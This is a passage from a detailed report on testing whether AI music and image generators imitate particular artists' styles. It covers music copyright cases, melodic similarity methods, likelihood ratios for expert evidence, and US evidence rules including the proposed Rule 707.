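Commercial services may block or replace an artist's name in a prompt, so a researcher who types one in may not be testing its effect. For *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*, Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025) collected the prompts, tags and lyrics of 101,953 songs that Suno and Udio users published between May and October 2024. Suno refused artists' names in the field that describes the style of the music. Udio usually replaced them with general tags and kept a record of the change. The researchers found 1,000 such replacements, covering 703 artists, among 20,519 Udio songs.

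Udio's replacements varied in detail. For Drake, it substituted a list that included "male vocalist", "pop rap", "introspective" and "bittersweet", but for J. S. Bach it used only "classical music" and "baroque music". The list for a given artist could also change from one request to the next.

Comparing prompts with and without an artist's name is the most useful control for image generators, but the results are harder to interpret when a music generator replaces the name with tags. If Udio turns "Drake" into a list of tags, the researcher is comparing two descriptions, and a likeness shows only that the tags are enough to produce it. If the song doesn't sound like Drake, the model may still associate his name with his music, because the test never gave it the name. Comparing Drake with Bach would partly measure how much detail Udio put into each list.

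The results also apply only to the date of the test. Coelho found that Udio accepted Glass's name in May 2024, but by February 2025 it replaced the name in the same prompt. A refusal shows how the service responds to users, but testing the underlying model requires direct access to it or the company's cooperation.

### A protocol for music

The voice needs its own score for legal as well as technical reasons. A singer's claim over an imitated voice, as in *Isbell v. Suno*, concerns identity, whereas the German case *GEMA v. Suno* concerns copyright in songs. Audio embeddings of a full mix would blend the evidence for these two kinds of claim. Software can separate the vocals from the instruments, and the choice of network depends partly on whether this is done. Salvi and colleagues found that a network trained on speech was almost as good as their singing network on unaccompanied vocals,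 but had about twice its error rate on their own collection of full songs.

Recordings from the same session can make a voice look easier to identify than it is. Kato's best method named the wrong actor in about 2.6% of tests, but the error rate was 13.0% when the reference and test recordings came from different sessions. A music test should therefore put all songs from an album in either the reference set or the test set, not both.

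*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* notes that developers used different methods to check six music generation systems for copied training works, so "none found" applies only to the kinds of copying that each method can detect. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* adds that comparing spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time, finds memorised recordings more reliably than searching with embeddings.

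With these changes, the procedure for images becomes the following:

1. Decide which layers the complaint concerns. A test for an instrumental composer such as Einaudi can leave out the voice.
2. Collect the artist's authentic recordings and those of decoys in the same genre. For singers, include decoys with a similar range and way of singing.
3. Check on authentic recordings, layer by layer, that the scores can tell the artist from the closest decoy. Drop any score that can't.
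4. Record the service, its version, the date and the exact prompt, including any replacement the service makes.
5. Write new lyrics and use them in every condition. The artist's own lyrics belong in a separate test, because they may lead the generator to the original song.
6. Generate songs with the artist's name, without a name and with each decoy's name. Use the same random starting points if the software allows it. Keep every song and count refusals and replaced names separately.
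7. Search for near-copies with version matching and spectrogram comparison, and report them separately.
8. Split the remaining songs into vocals and instruments. Score the instruments with audio embeddings chosen in advance, and the vocals with singer verification. For habits of melody and harmony, train a classifier on the notes of the artist's and decoys' songs.
9. Set the cut-off for voices using generated singing as well as real recordings, and allow the answer "no match".
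10. Ask listeners who don't know the prompts to judge the delivery, with authentic songs and decoys mixed in.
11. Report how often the artist ranks first for each layer and condition, without combining the layers into one number.

Suppose a generator makes 100 songs with a singer's name in the prompt and 100 without it. Her instrumental tracks are the closest match for 60 of the songs made with her name and 55 of those made without it. Her voice is the closest match for 20 songs with the name and one without. The backing is mostly what the generator produces for that genre anyway, but adding her name makes the voice resemble hers more often. If the service had replaced her name with tags, the same numbers would show only that the tags were enough to produce a voice like hers.

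## What music experts, listeners and algorithms have shown in copyright cases

Musicologists, juries, panels of listeners and computer programs have all judged the same pairs of songs from copyright cases. Most of these disputes concern the tune, so the results apply mainly to melody and harmony and much less to an artist's production or voice.

### The musicologist's work

A musicologist who testifies as an expert witness usually does the following:

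1. Transcribe the disputed passages into notation and move them to the same key.
2. Line up the two passages, note by note and chord by chord.
3. List the elements they share. Musicologize's *Swirsky v. Carey*, an article from a forensic musicologist's website, names melody, harmony, rhythm, pitch, tempo and structure.
4. Search earlier music, which lawyers call prior art, for each shared element and for the combination. Set aside whatever other composers were already using.

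A copyright claim can fail if the owner's expert does not account for earlier music. In *Johannsongs-Publishing, Ltd. v. Rolf Lovland*, the owner of the 1977 Icelandic song "Söknuður" argued that "You Raise Me Up" had copied it. The trial judge excluded the reports of the owner's expert, Judith Finell, because she had not filtered out similarities that came from earlier music. The judge admitted the reports of the opposing expert, Lawrence Ferrara, who traced many of the shared features to the "Londonderry Air", the tune of "Danny Boy". The owner then had no expert evidence to contradict Ferrara's, so the defendants won without a trial. The Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling in 2021.

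Searching for prior art serves much the same purpose as including decoy artists in a style test, since both show how much of a similarity is also found in other music. But prior art has to be older than the plaintiff's song, while decoy artists can be contemporaries of the artist being tested.

### Experts and ordinary listeners

US courts also rely on the impression of ordinary listeners. This lay listener test comes from *Arnstein v. Porter*, in which the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of copying his songs. As with pictures, the Ninth Circuit puts expert analysis (the extrinsic test) before the jury's overall impression (the intrinsic test). New York's federal courts use experts mainly to help show copying. Weintraub's *Ninth Circuit Refuses to Adopt “Ordinary Observer” Test for Substantial Similarity* (2021) reports that in the "You Raise Me Up" case, the Ninth Circuit declined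 to switch to New York's approach.

In *Swirsky v. Carey* (2004), the Ninth Circuit revived a claim against Mariah Carey that a trial judge had dismissed after comparing the notes of two choruses. It held that a judge may not simply compare "numerical representations of pitch sequences", because expert testimony would then be unnecessary. The court applied the same reasoning in *Sound and Color LLC v. Smith* (2025), a dispute over the hooks of "Dancing with Strangers" and Sam Smith and Normani's "Dancing with a Stranger". If the plaintiff's evidence shows enough disagreement about similarity, the case goes to a jury. A low melody score would therefore not be enough to end a case, though an expert could include it in a fuller analysis.

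### "Blurred Lines", "Dark Horse" and "Thinking Out Loud"

"Blurred Lines", a 2013 hit by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, has much of the feel of Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up" (1977), but the two share no long stretch of melody. Both men admitted that Gaye's song had inspired them, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2018). Finell, testifying for Gaye's family, described a "constellation" of similarities that included a signature phrase, the hooks, the bass and the keyboard parts. The opposing expert, Sandy Wilbur, found no substantial similarity in any of them. The jury sided with the family, which won more than $5 million.

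In *Pharrell Williams v. Frankie Gaye* (2018), the Ninth Circuit majority upheld the jury's verdict for the Gaye family on narrow grounds. It held that the trial judge had properly admitted the expert testimony and that some evidence of similarity supported the verdict, but it did not decide for itself whether the songs were substantially similar. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen dissented, arguing that the ruling let the family "copyright a musical style", which the majority denied. The verdict is the closest any prominent US music case has come to punishing style imitation, but it is a weak precedent for doing so because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact.

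In *Gray v. Hudson*, the rapper Marcus Gray claimed that Katy Perry's "Dark Horse" copied a repeating eight-note figure from his song "Joyful Noise". His expert, Todd Decker, testified that several features matched, including the figure's length, its even rhythm and much of its pitch sequence, but accepted that no single one would have been enough. Perry's expert, Ferrara, found similar material in older tunes such as "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas". A jury awarded about $2.8 million in 2019, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision in 2022. The court considered the shared elements commonplace and feared that protecting them would create a monopoly over short pitch sequences, or even the minor scale.

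Two groups of rights owners sued Ed Sheeran separately, claiming that his "Thinking Out Loud" took a four-chord progression, and the way the chords arrive slightly ahead of the beat, from Gaye's "Let's Get It On". The experts disagreed about whether it mattered that the second chord is minor in Gaye's song and major in Sheeran's. Ferrara, again for the defence, also listed earlier songs with the same progression. A jury cleared Sheeran in one case in 2023. Judge Stanton dismissed the other because the combination of the chords and their timing was too common to protect. The Supreme Court refused to revive that suit in June 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Bad Bunny wins crucial reggaeton ‘dembow’ rhythm ruling*.

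According to Music Business Worldwide, a run of rulings has narrowed copyright in the shared building blocks of songs. The trend is real but uneven. In *Sound and Color*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that the hook deserved only thin protection, which covers little more than near-identical copies. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Williams v. Gaye* (2018), the court had reasoned in *Williams* that musical compositions are not confined to a narrow range of expression.

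### The dembow rhythm

The largest current case is about dembow, the drum pattern behind reggaeton. Cleveland "Clevie" Browne and the estate of Wycliffe "Steely" Johnson say that it comes from the duo's 1989 track "Fish Market". They sued in 2021, and the case now involves about 1,800 songs by more than a hundred artists, including Bad Bunny, Daddy Yankee and Drake.

In July 2026 Judge André Birotte Jr. left the question of originality to a jury. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Browne v. Donalds* (2026), the two sides' experts gave credible but conflicting accounts of which elements the tracks contained, how these worked together and whether they were commonplace, which Birotte called a "battle of the experts". He let Browne testify about how he had made the pattern, but not give an expert opinion on whether it was original. Brian McBrearty, a forensic musicologist who had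 predicted that the case would quickly fail, complained in *The Reggaeton Case Survives Again, And Nothing About It Got Better* (2026) that the judge had written 44 pages without deciding whether any element was protectable.

Birotte reversed himself on 1 September. The plaintiffs claimed a particular selection and arrangement of drum and bass parts, set out in a two-bar transcription, but they had not shown that any one work they owned contained all of it. The parts might appear separately in "Fish Market" and its later versions, but Birotte held that the plaintiffs could not combine them into a new work for the lawsuit. He called this "an attempt to create the asserted copyrighted work through the litigation itself". He added that a judge, not a jury, must determine which work is at issue.

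On 4 December Judge Birotte refused to reconsider his ruling. The defence called the transcription an amalgam. *Judge Denies Reconsideration in Reggaeton Dembow Copyright Case* (Costa, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer denied having built "some sort of Frankenstein" and insisted that the transcription matched the version of "Fish Market" deposited with the Copyright Office. Birotte acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit might disagree with him, and the plaintiffs plan to appeal, according to Metro Puerto Rico's *Bad Bunny y Daddy Yankee logran otra victoria judicial en defensa del reguetón* (2026). Claims that particular songs sampled the original recording remain in the case.

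Birotte has not ruled on whether the rhythm is original, so nobody can yet cite the case for the view that a beat is unprotectable, as McBrearty (2026) points out in *Baby step in the right direction for the Reggaeton Case*. His reasoning is still bad news for artists who complain that their style was imitated. An expert on an artist's style collects features from many works, and perhaps no single work contains them all. Together those features describe the style well, but under Birotte's ruling the artist could not claim the combination as the work that was copied.

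### Predicting decisions from melodies

Several researchers have tested whether software can predict court decisions in music copyright cases. *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early success by Müllensiefen and Pendzich (2009). Their program reduced each melody to the steps between its notes and compared the patterns in the two disputed songs. It gave more weight to shared patterns that were rare in a database of 14,063 pop songs. The best version matched 18 of 20 court decisions.

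Weighting patterns by their frequency in pop music is only a rough automatic substitute for a prior-art search, because a pattern's frequency does not show whether anyone used it before the plaintiff did. Müllensiefen and Pendzich also chose whichever of several versions did best on these 20 cases, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

Savage, Cronin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Music Copyright Infringement*, used a simpler measure, percent melodic identity (PMI). They borrowed it from genetics, where researchers align DNA sequences to see how much of them is the same. The software moves both melodies into the same key, gives every note the same length and inserts gaps where they improve the match. It then counts the identical notes:

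PMI = 100 × identical notes / average length of the two melodies

Take a melody of seven notes, E D C D E E G, and one of five, E C D F G. The best alignment is:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First melody | E | D | C | D | E | E | G |
| Second melody | E | – | C | D | – | F | G |

Four notes are identical (E, C, D and G) and the average length is 6, so the PMI is 100 × 4 / 6 ≈ 67%. The PMI would be the same if the second melody had a completely different rhythm.

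Savage and colleagues applied percent melodic identity (PMI) to the 20 cases that Müllensiefen and Pendzich had used. Courts found no infringement in 11 of the 13 cases with a PMI below 50% and found infringement in 5 of the 7 above it, so a 50% threshold matched 16 of the 20 decisions (80%). Always predicting no infringement would have matched 13 (65%).

Savage and colleagues attribute the four misses to factors other than melody. In *Selle v. Gibb*, the melodies were strikingly alike, but the plaintiff could not show that the Bee Gees had access to his song. In *Grand Upright v. Warner*, the similarity was in the lyrics. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers looked for them after seeing which cases PMI got wrong, and similar factors may have helped decide some of the cases it got right.

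Of the cases that PMI got wrong, *Fantasy v. Fogerty* matters most for style. John Fogerty had written "Run Through the Jungle" for his band Creedence Clearwater Revival, and Fantasy, which owned the song, claimed that his later solo song "The Old Man Down the Road" copied it. Fogerty played his guitar in the witness box to show that the songs were alike because of the way he wrote, and the jury cleared him. Two songs can therefore score high on PMI because they share a composer's habits, which is the kind of similarity a style test is meant to detect.

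### Forty cases and 51 listeners

Yuan and colleagues tested people and software on the same cases. From a database of 301 music copyright disputes, they took the 40 that had recordings of both songs and a final outcome based largely on similarity. The cases dated from 1915 to 2018. Thirty were from the US and the rest from the UK, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, China and Taiwan. Courts found infringement in 18 cases and no infringement in 22, so always answering "no infringement" would be right 55% of the time.

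The researchers prepared three versions of the disputed passages, which lasted 25 seconds on average. The first was the original recording. The second was the melody alone, played on a computer piano in the same key and at the same tempo for both songs. The third was the lyrics as text, though six instrumental cases had no lyrics version. Of the 51 participants, 28 heard the recordings and 23 judged the melodies and lyrics. All of them read instructions adapted from those that US juries receive, then rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5 and said whether the later song infringed.

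On average, participants agreed with the court in 57.9% of cases after hearing the recordings, 57.5% after hearing the melodies and 51.5% after reading the lyrics. The first two figures are barely higher than the rate from always answering "no infringement". Participants were reluctant to find infringement, so they often agreed with the court when it found none but often disagreed when it found some.

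Participants' ratings were more useful for ranking the cases. Pairs that courts had found to infringe tended to get higher ratings than the others. With the cut-off that best separated the two groups, ratings from participants who heard recordings matched 83% of decisions. Percent melodic identity (PMI) matched 75% with its best cut-off of 44.6%, and Musly, a program that compares overall sound, matched 68%. Ratings based on lyrics alone remained at chance.

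The difference between 83% and 75% is only three cases. The researchers chose the cut-offs for all these figures using the same 40 cases on which they measured success. When they applied two cut-offs from earlier studies to PMI, it matched 68% and 70%, and Musly fell to 60%. They did not report a similar check for the listeners, so 83% is probably too high an estimate for new cases.

The lyrics result may partly reflect the participants' first language, since 48 of the 51 were native speakers of Chinese and most of the lyrics were in English. It is therefore weak evidence of whether native English speakers would recognise copied words.

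PMI also correlated with the participants' ratings of the bare melodies, at 0.77. For full recordings the correlation was only 0.41, and Musly's ratings had almost no relation to how similar people found the songs. In the case over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" and the Chiffons' "He's So Fine", more than half the notes matched, and the judge held that Harrison had copied subconsciously. Yet people who heard the recordings rated the songs below 2 out of 5 for similarity.

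In *Vargas v. Pfizer*, by contrast, the two tracks had nearly identical drum patterns and sounds, but the judge dismissed the claim because the pattern was so common that the second composer could have come up with it independently. Neither the participants nor the programs could have known that from the two recordings.

Yuan and colleagues left out disputes that depended on whether the shared material was protectable at all, for instance because both songs had taken it from older music. All the accuracy figures therefore provide little evidence about disputes such as those over "Dark Horse" and "Thinking Out Loud", in which common musical building blocks were the main issue.

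Court decisions are also an imperfect standard, because the cases that reach a verdict are unusually doubtful. Owners rarely pay for a trial they are sure to lose, and publishers settle when the copying is obvious. In one Japanese dispute in the collection, the two melodies were identical and the publisher admitted infringement. Experts still argue about some of the verdicts. In the "Blurred Lines" case, the signature phrase that Finell had emphasised had a PMI of 45%. Savage and colleagues counted the phrase, but not the whole songs, as substantially similar. Yuan and colleagues later calculated that two random melodies from the same scales would match as closely about one time in five.

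### How orchestration sways listeners

Yuan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lund (2011) asked lay listeners to judge melodies from two cases, *Swirsky v. Carey* and *Gaste v. Kaiserman*. She changed features such as the tempo, key and instruments but kept the melodies the same. Listeners' opinions about infringement changed with the arrangement, and Lund concluded that the lay listener test is flawed.

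In the "Blurred Lines" trial, the judge limited the Gaye family's rights to the written score deposited with the Copyright Office, because Marvin Gaye's song dated from before current copyright law took effect. The parties argued over whether the jury should hear the commercial recording or only a performance of the score.

Yuan and colleagues expected listeners to agree with the courts most often when they heard only the melody, but listeners agreed at least as often when they heard the recordings. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lund's conclusion, because judges and juries may also be swayed by the sound of the recordings, in which case listeners and courts could be making the same mistake.

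### Newer programs and experiments

*Quantitative Analysis of Melodic Similarity in Music Copyright Infringement Cases* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares disputed melodies by splitting them into "words", short sequences of notes that often occur together. The program learned these words from about 18,000 Dutch folk melodies, and it gives more weight to words that are prominent in both songs or rare elsewhere. It can show which phrases make two songs alike, which an expert could check and explain to a jury.

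The method matched the court decisions in 79% of 39 cases from Yuan and colleagues and in 94% of an earlier set of 17. These are the best results from many combinations of settings, and the best settings differed between the two sets. The researchers analysed 108 of the 116 cases they collected, and the method did less well on that larger set. Like PMI, it agreed better with listeners' ratings than with court decisions.

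| Method | Cases | Decisions matched | Always answering "no infringement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müllensiefen and Pendzich | 20 | 90% | 65% |
| PMI (Savage and colleagues) | 20 | 80% | 65% |
| PMI (Yuan and colleagues) | 40 | 75% | 55% |
| Musly (Yuan and colleagues) | 40 | 68% | 55% |
| Listeners, full recordings (Yuan and colleagues) | 40 | 83% | 55% |
| Weighted melodic "words" (Park and colleagues) | 39 | 79% | 54% |

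All of these melody programs need notes, which someone has to transcribe from the recording. In *MelodySim*, Lu, Geist and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compare melodies directly from audio. They made three variations of each of 1,568 instrumental pieces, changing the instruments, chords, tempo and key but keeping the melody almost intact. The network distinguished versions of one piece from unrelated pieces with 97% accuracy.

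That test was easy because the unrelated pieces were paired at random and one in seven of the matching pairs was a piece paired with itself. In Yuan and colleagues' earlier experiment, people were also nearly always right about random pairs, but their judgments matched only about 50% to 60% of decisions on disputed pairs. Lu and colleagues did not test the network on court cases, and they acknowledge that it may respond to more than melody. In their listening study, 12 people rated the variations as more alike than unrelated pieces in other respects too (3.94 versus 2.27 on a seven-point scale).

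Nobody has yet measured how much each musical element contributes to an impression of plagiarism. In *Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach*, Hwang and Hwang (2024) propose an experiment to measure this, but they report no results. They plan to write short piano pieces and change the melody, chords and rhythm separately, by about 0%, 30%, 50% or 100%. Listeners would then say whether each altered piece sounds plagiarised.

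### From one song to an artist's style

A generated song in an artist's style may have a low PMI with every song the artist has written. Programs that compare melodies look for a shared tune, as version matching does, so they would correctly find no copying but miss the imitation of style.

Running the program against the artist's whole catalogue does not solve this. Suppose an unrelated song has a 1% chance of scoring above 50% against any one song. If the artist has 200 songs and the comparisons are independent, the chance that it scores above 50% against at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. In this example, an expert who reported only the highest score would make most unrelated songs look like imitations. The 50% threshold also comes from disputes over pairs of songs and has no meaning for a body of work.

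Weighting by rarity is easier to adapt. A researcher could look for melodic turns that recur across an artist's songs but are rare in songs by decoy artists from the same genre, then count how often they occur in songs generated with and without the artist's name. The researcher would search the decoys' catalogues as a musicologist searches for prior art, and would not count a melodic turn as the artist's own if it appeared there often.

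Participants in a study by Yuan and colleagues were poor at deciding whether a song infringed but better at ranking pairs of songs by similarity. A style test could therefore generate one song with the target artist's name in the prompt and another with a decoy artist's name, then ask people which sounds more like the target artist.

In a dispute over a melody, the arrangement is a distraction, but it can be a large part of an artist's style, so Lund's finding has the opposite significance here. A test could play listeners each generated song both as a full recording and as a piano version of the tune. If they recognise the artist only in the recording, the likeness lies in the arrangement or the voice, and a musicologist comparing only the notes would miss it.

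## How strong the evidence would be in court

When an expert testifies that a test has found imitation, the court needs to know how often the test finds imitation where there is none. A likelihood ratio expresses this in one number. Mosteller and Wallace calculated one for each word in the disputed *Federalist* essays, and the same calculation works for a finding that a model imitates an artist:

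Likelihood ratio = chance of the finding if the model imitates the artist / chance of the finding if it does not

For a yes-or-no test, the numerator is the share of real imitations the test detects, and the denominator is its false positive rate.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 artists complain that a model imitates them, and it really does imitate 200 of them. A test detects 80% of the real imitations. Its false positive rate might be 5%, or 30% if the artists have close competitors whose work the test confuses with theirs.

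| | False positive rate of 5% | False positive rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct findings (80% of 200) | 160 | 160 |
| False findings (5% or 30% of 800) | 40 | 240 |
| All findings of imitation | 200 | 400 |
| Share of findings that are right | 80% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio | 80 / 5 = 16 | 80 / 30 ≈ 2.7 |

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer with less arithmetic. Before the test, the odds that a complaint is justified are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by the stronger test's ratio of 16 gives odds of 4 to 1, which is 80%. Multiplying by the weaker test's ratio of 2.7 gives odds of about 2 to 3, which is 40%. In most US civil cases the claimant has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true. The weaker test raises the probability that a complaint is justified from 20% to 40%, so a claimant would still need other evidence to win.

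A false-alarm rate as high as 30% is plausible. Even for the artists who passed Frochte's check, about three in ten comparisons with the closest competitor gave the wrong result. But that figure is the rate of wrongly ordered pairs of real works, not of false alarms about generated pictures, so an expert could not put it directly into the formula.

Lawyers and experts often misread a false positive rate of 5% as a 95% chance that the finding is right. In the example, that chance is 80%. If the model had imitated only 20 of the 1,000 artists, the same test would produce 16 correct findings and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter would be right. Nobody knows what share of real complaints is justified. An expert should therefore report the likelihood ratio and let the court combine it with the other evidence, such as prompt logs or proof that the developer had the artist's works.

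The likelihood ratio is only as reliable as the tests used to estimate it. If an expert tests 20 artists whom the model has not imitated and gets no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The likelihood ratio could then be as low as 6, assuming the test detects 80% of real imitations.

An expert who uses two scores can validly multiply their ratios, as Mosteller and Wallace did with words, only if the scores make their mistakes independently. CSD began as a copy of CLIP, so the two will often be wrong about the same pictures, and multiplying 16 by 16 to get 256 would greatly exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

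### When the true source is not among the candidates

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, and a large ratio doesn't help if a third explanation is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a likeness as close as the one in dispute appears in 40% of pictures when a model imitates the claimant and in 1% when it imitates one of the decoy artists. The ratio is 40. But the model may have learned from a follower of the claimant whom the expert left out, and such a likeness might appear in 35% of pictures that imitate the follower. The ratio between the claimant and the follower is then about 1.1, which is almost no evidence that the model imitated the claimant.

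A reader can often see this problem in the expert's results. If the percentages for the named candidates add up to 100, the software had to choose one of them, however poor the match. Another sign is that the generated picture is much less similar to the chosen artist's works than those works usually are to each other.

Allowing the answer "none of these", as ArtSavant does, avoids a forced choice. This helps when the votes are scattered over many painters, but if a follower of the claimant is missing from the collection, work in that follower's style could still send most of the votes to the claimant. Both sides should therefore name the claimant's followers and closest colleagues before the test. The expert can also remove one of the decoys from the collection, as ArtSavant did, and test the software on that decoy's real works. If the software confidently credits them to the claimant, it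 would probably do the same with the work of anyone else who is missing.

### When one party makes the choices

Each side's expert works for a party that wants a particular answer. Neither needs to falsify anything to reach it, because published studies show that ordinary choices about how to measure style can change the result substantially.

ArtSavant flagged far fewer artists when the prompts described unrelated subjects than when they named paintings. A claimant could therefore truthfully report a test that used titles, while a developer could truthfully report one that left them out. A developer could also run its tests on a public service that blocks artists' names and present the refusals as proof that the model cannot imitate anyone.

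A claimant could easily fill a set of exhibits by selecting outputs. A test with a false positive rate of 5% reports about 50 of 1,000 pictures that imitate nobody as imitations. A claimant may fairly pick out one output that reproduces a protected work, because it may infringe even if the other 999 do not. But that output is weak evidence of how often the model produces a likeness.

A claimant can make the reference pool look more distinctive by leaving out atypical works. A developer can add early pieces, drawings and work in a client's house style until the pool has no clear centre. Even a reasonable rule for inclusion changes some results. In *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, 18 of 80 artists failed the check when the pools contained every work that a collector of public files would find, and 15 failed when Frochte kept only works that the source attributed to the artist's own hand.

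An expert has the most freedom in choosing the score. When Frochte replaced the median with another statistic, between a third and nearly half of the artists who failed his check were different. Mukherjee and Chang object that pairwise scores in general require an analyst to choose the mean, the median or some other summary without a principled reason. An expert can also try several networks and report only one. If five scores each have a false positive rate of 5% and err independently, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%.

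| Choice | Sign that a party may have selected | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Every prompt describes one of the artist's famous works, or every prompt asks for something the artist never made | Both sides add prompts to one list and close it before anyone generates a picture |
| Outputs | The expert shows pictures without saying how many the model made, or the file numbers have gaps | The expert keeps every file and its settings, scores them all and gives the other side a copy |
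| Reference pool | A period, a medium or a group of works is missing without a stated reason | Someone who has not seen the generated pictures applies a written rule for inclusion, and the other side may repeat the test with its own pool |
| Score | The network or formula differs from the one in the check on authentic works, or the expert does not say what else they tried | The expert names the network, image size and formula in advance and discloses every score they calculated |

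Federal Rule of Evidence 706 also lets a judge who doubts both sides appoint a neutral expert. The two sides would still have to agree on what the expert should test, because even an impartial test is useless if it uses the wrong model or the wrong decade of the artist's work.

### Daubert and Rule 702

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a qualified expert and sets four conditions. The testimony must help the judge or jury with a fact in the case, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the party calling the expert must show that these conditions are more likely than not met. Before then, many courts left such questions to the jury.

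In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges several factors for deciding whether an expert's method is reliable: whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant specialists accept it. The factors are a guide, so a method can fall short on one and still be admissible. The Court later required judges to check the reliability of every kind of expert testimony, including that of art historians and musicologists.

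Researchers have published and tested most of the scores, and publication also helps show peer review. But a court will ask whether the tests resemble the dispute. CSD was tested on WikiArt paintings. A claim that a current model imitates a living illustrator involves different art, generated pictures and a different question. The expert can close part of this gap by repeating the test on the claimant's own works and those of close colleagues.

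**Error rate.** Published accuracy figures mostly concern real works, and the AUC against the closest competitor is much lower than the headline figure. Only small controls, such as Casper and colleagues' test with made-up names, come close to measuring a false positive rate for imitation. An expert will usually have to measure that rate for each case by running the whole procedure on pictures the model made in the names of comparable artists and counting how often it wrongly identifies the claimant. This takes a lot of work, but the expert can't calculate a likelihood ratio without it.

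There is no common standard for computing a style score. Frochte reviewed three studies that used CSD to evaluate generators. One did not state how many reference works it used, and the others used one and ten. The public version of CSD shrinks each picture until its shorter side is 224 pixels, then crops it to the central square. When Frochte used a larger image together with CSLS, the AUC on random pairs rose from 0.891 to 0.911. Two experts who both say they used CSD may therefore have calculated different things. A written protocol that both sides can repeat is the best available substitute for a standard.

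**Acceptance.** Researchers who compare image generators widely use CSD. All three studies in Frochte's review used it to rank methods, and none treated a particular score as proof that a style was present. A party could therefore show that the field accepts the score for ranking, but not that it accepts a cut-off for deciding that a model imitates a particular artist. Frochte notes that his check does not test the separate use of comparing two models on the same artist, with the same prompts and reference works. Some state courts, including New York's, still make general acceptance the main test, which could matter to a singer bringing a right of publicity claim there.

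A reliable score can still fail the requirement that it help decide a fact in the case. In a copyright case, a high average similarity to 200 paintings does not help a jury decide whether one output took protected expression from one of them. It might help prove copying, however, if the controls make a shared genre an unlikely explanation. In a trade dress case, a survey of buyers would be more direct evidence than a similarity score.

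Excluding an expert can decide a case, as it did against the owner of the song "Söknuður". A style expert who compares a generated picture only with the claimant's works makes much the same mistake as that owner's expert, because the comparison doesn't show how much of the likeness also appears in other artists' work.

### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on software. The applicable rule is less clear when a party offers the software's answer alone, for example when an artist pays a website for a similarity report and presents the printout. The committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules proposed a new Rule 707 for such cases. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Furman (2026), gave the example of a machine-learning program that compares two works of art for similarity. Law360's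 *AI-Generated Evidence Rule Making Way To Public Comment* (2025) mentioned a digital analysis of whether two works in a copyright case are substantially similar.

The committee worries that a program may contain hidden errors and can't be cross-examined. The draft rule it published on 15 August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's four conditions to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. Most commenters thought that term was too broad. Some wanted the committee to wait until a real problem appeared, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, rejected the criticism that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts,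 writing that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule. It rewrote the text to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice to the other side and, in all but exceptional cases, an expert. It then held back the new draft so that technical specialists could examine it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

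Rule 707 is not law and may never be. The committee planned a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. It met in Boston on 15 October and began with a panel on deepfakes, which it treats as a separate problem (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the effort.

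Courts have had little occasion to rule on evidence of this kind. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported searching the case law up to January 2026 without finding any attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, described two recent cases on related technology in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), but neither involved art or music:

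- In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman had put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope to find out where her mail was going. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tried it once on a letter to her brother. An appeals court accepted this under the low standard for showing that evidence is genuine.
- In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors offered spreadsheets of decrypted messages with a certificate but no witness who understood how investigators had produced them. The trial judge refused to admit them without further proof of accuracy.

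An artist who offers a printout as evidence could get either response. The closest guidance on similarity itself still comes from music cases, where judges have required expert analysis and have not accepted numerical comparisons alone.

The draft's explanatory note is useful even without the rule, because it lists what a judge would want to know about any such program: whether its training data represent the kind of case at hand, whether anyone has validated it in similar circumstances, whether it keeps records that let others reproduce the result, and whether people independent of its developer have tested it. If nobody can explain how a program reached its answer, the judge should usually reject it, unless an expert can show through validation studies that it is rarely wrong. The note also warns against "function creep", the use of a program for something it was not made to do. Using CSD,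 which its developers built to sort and retrieve images, to prove copying would be a clear example.

### Would numbers make judgements more consistent?

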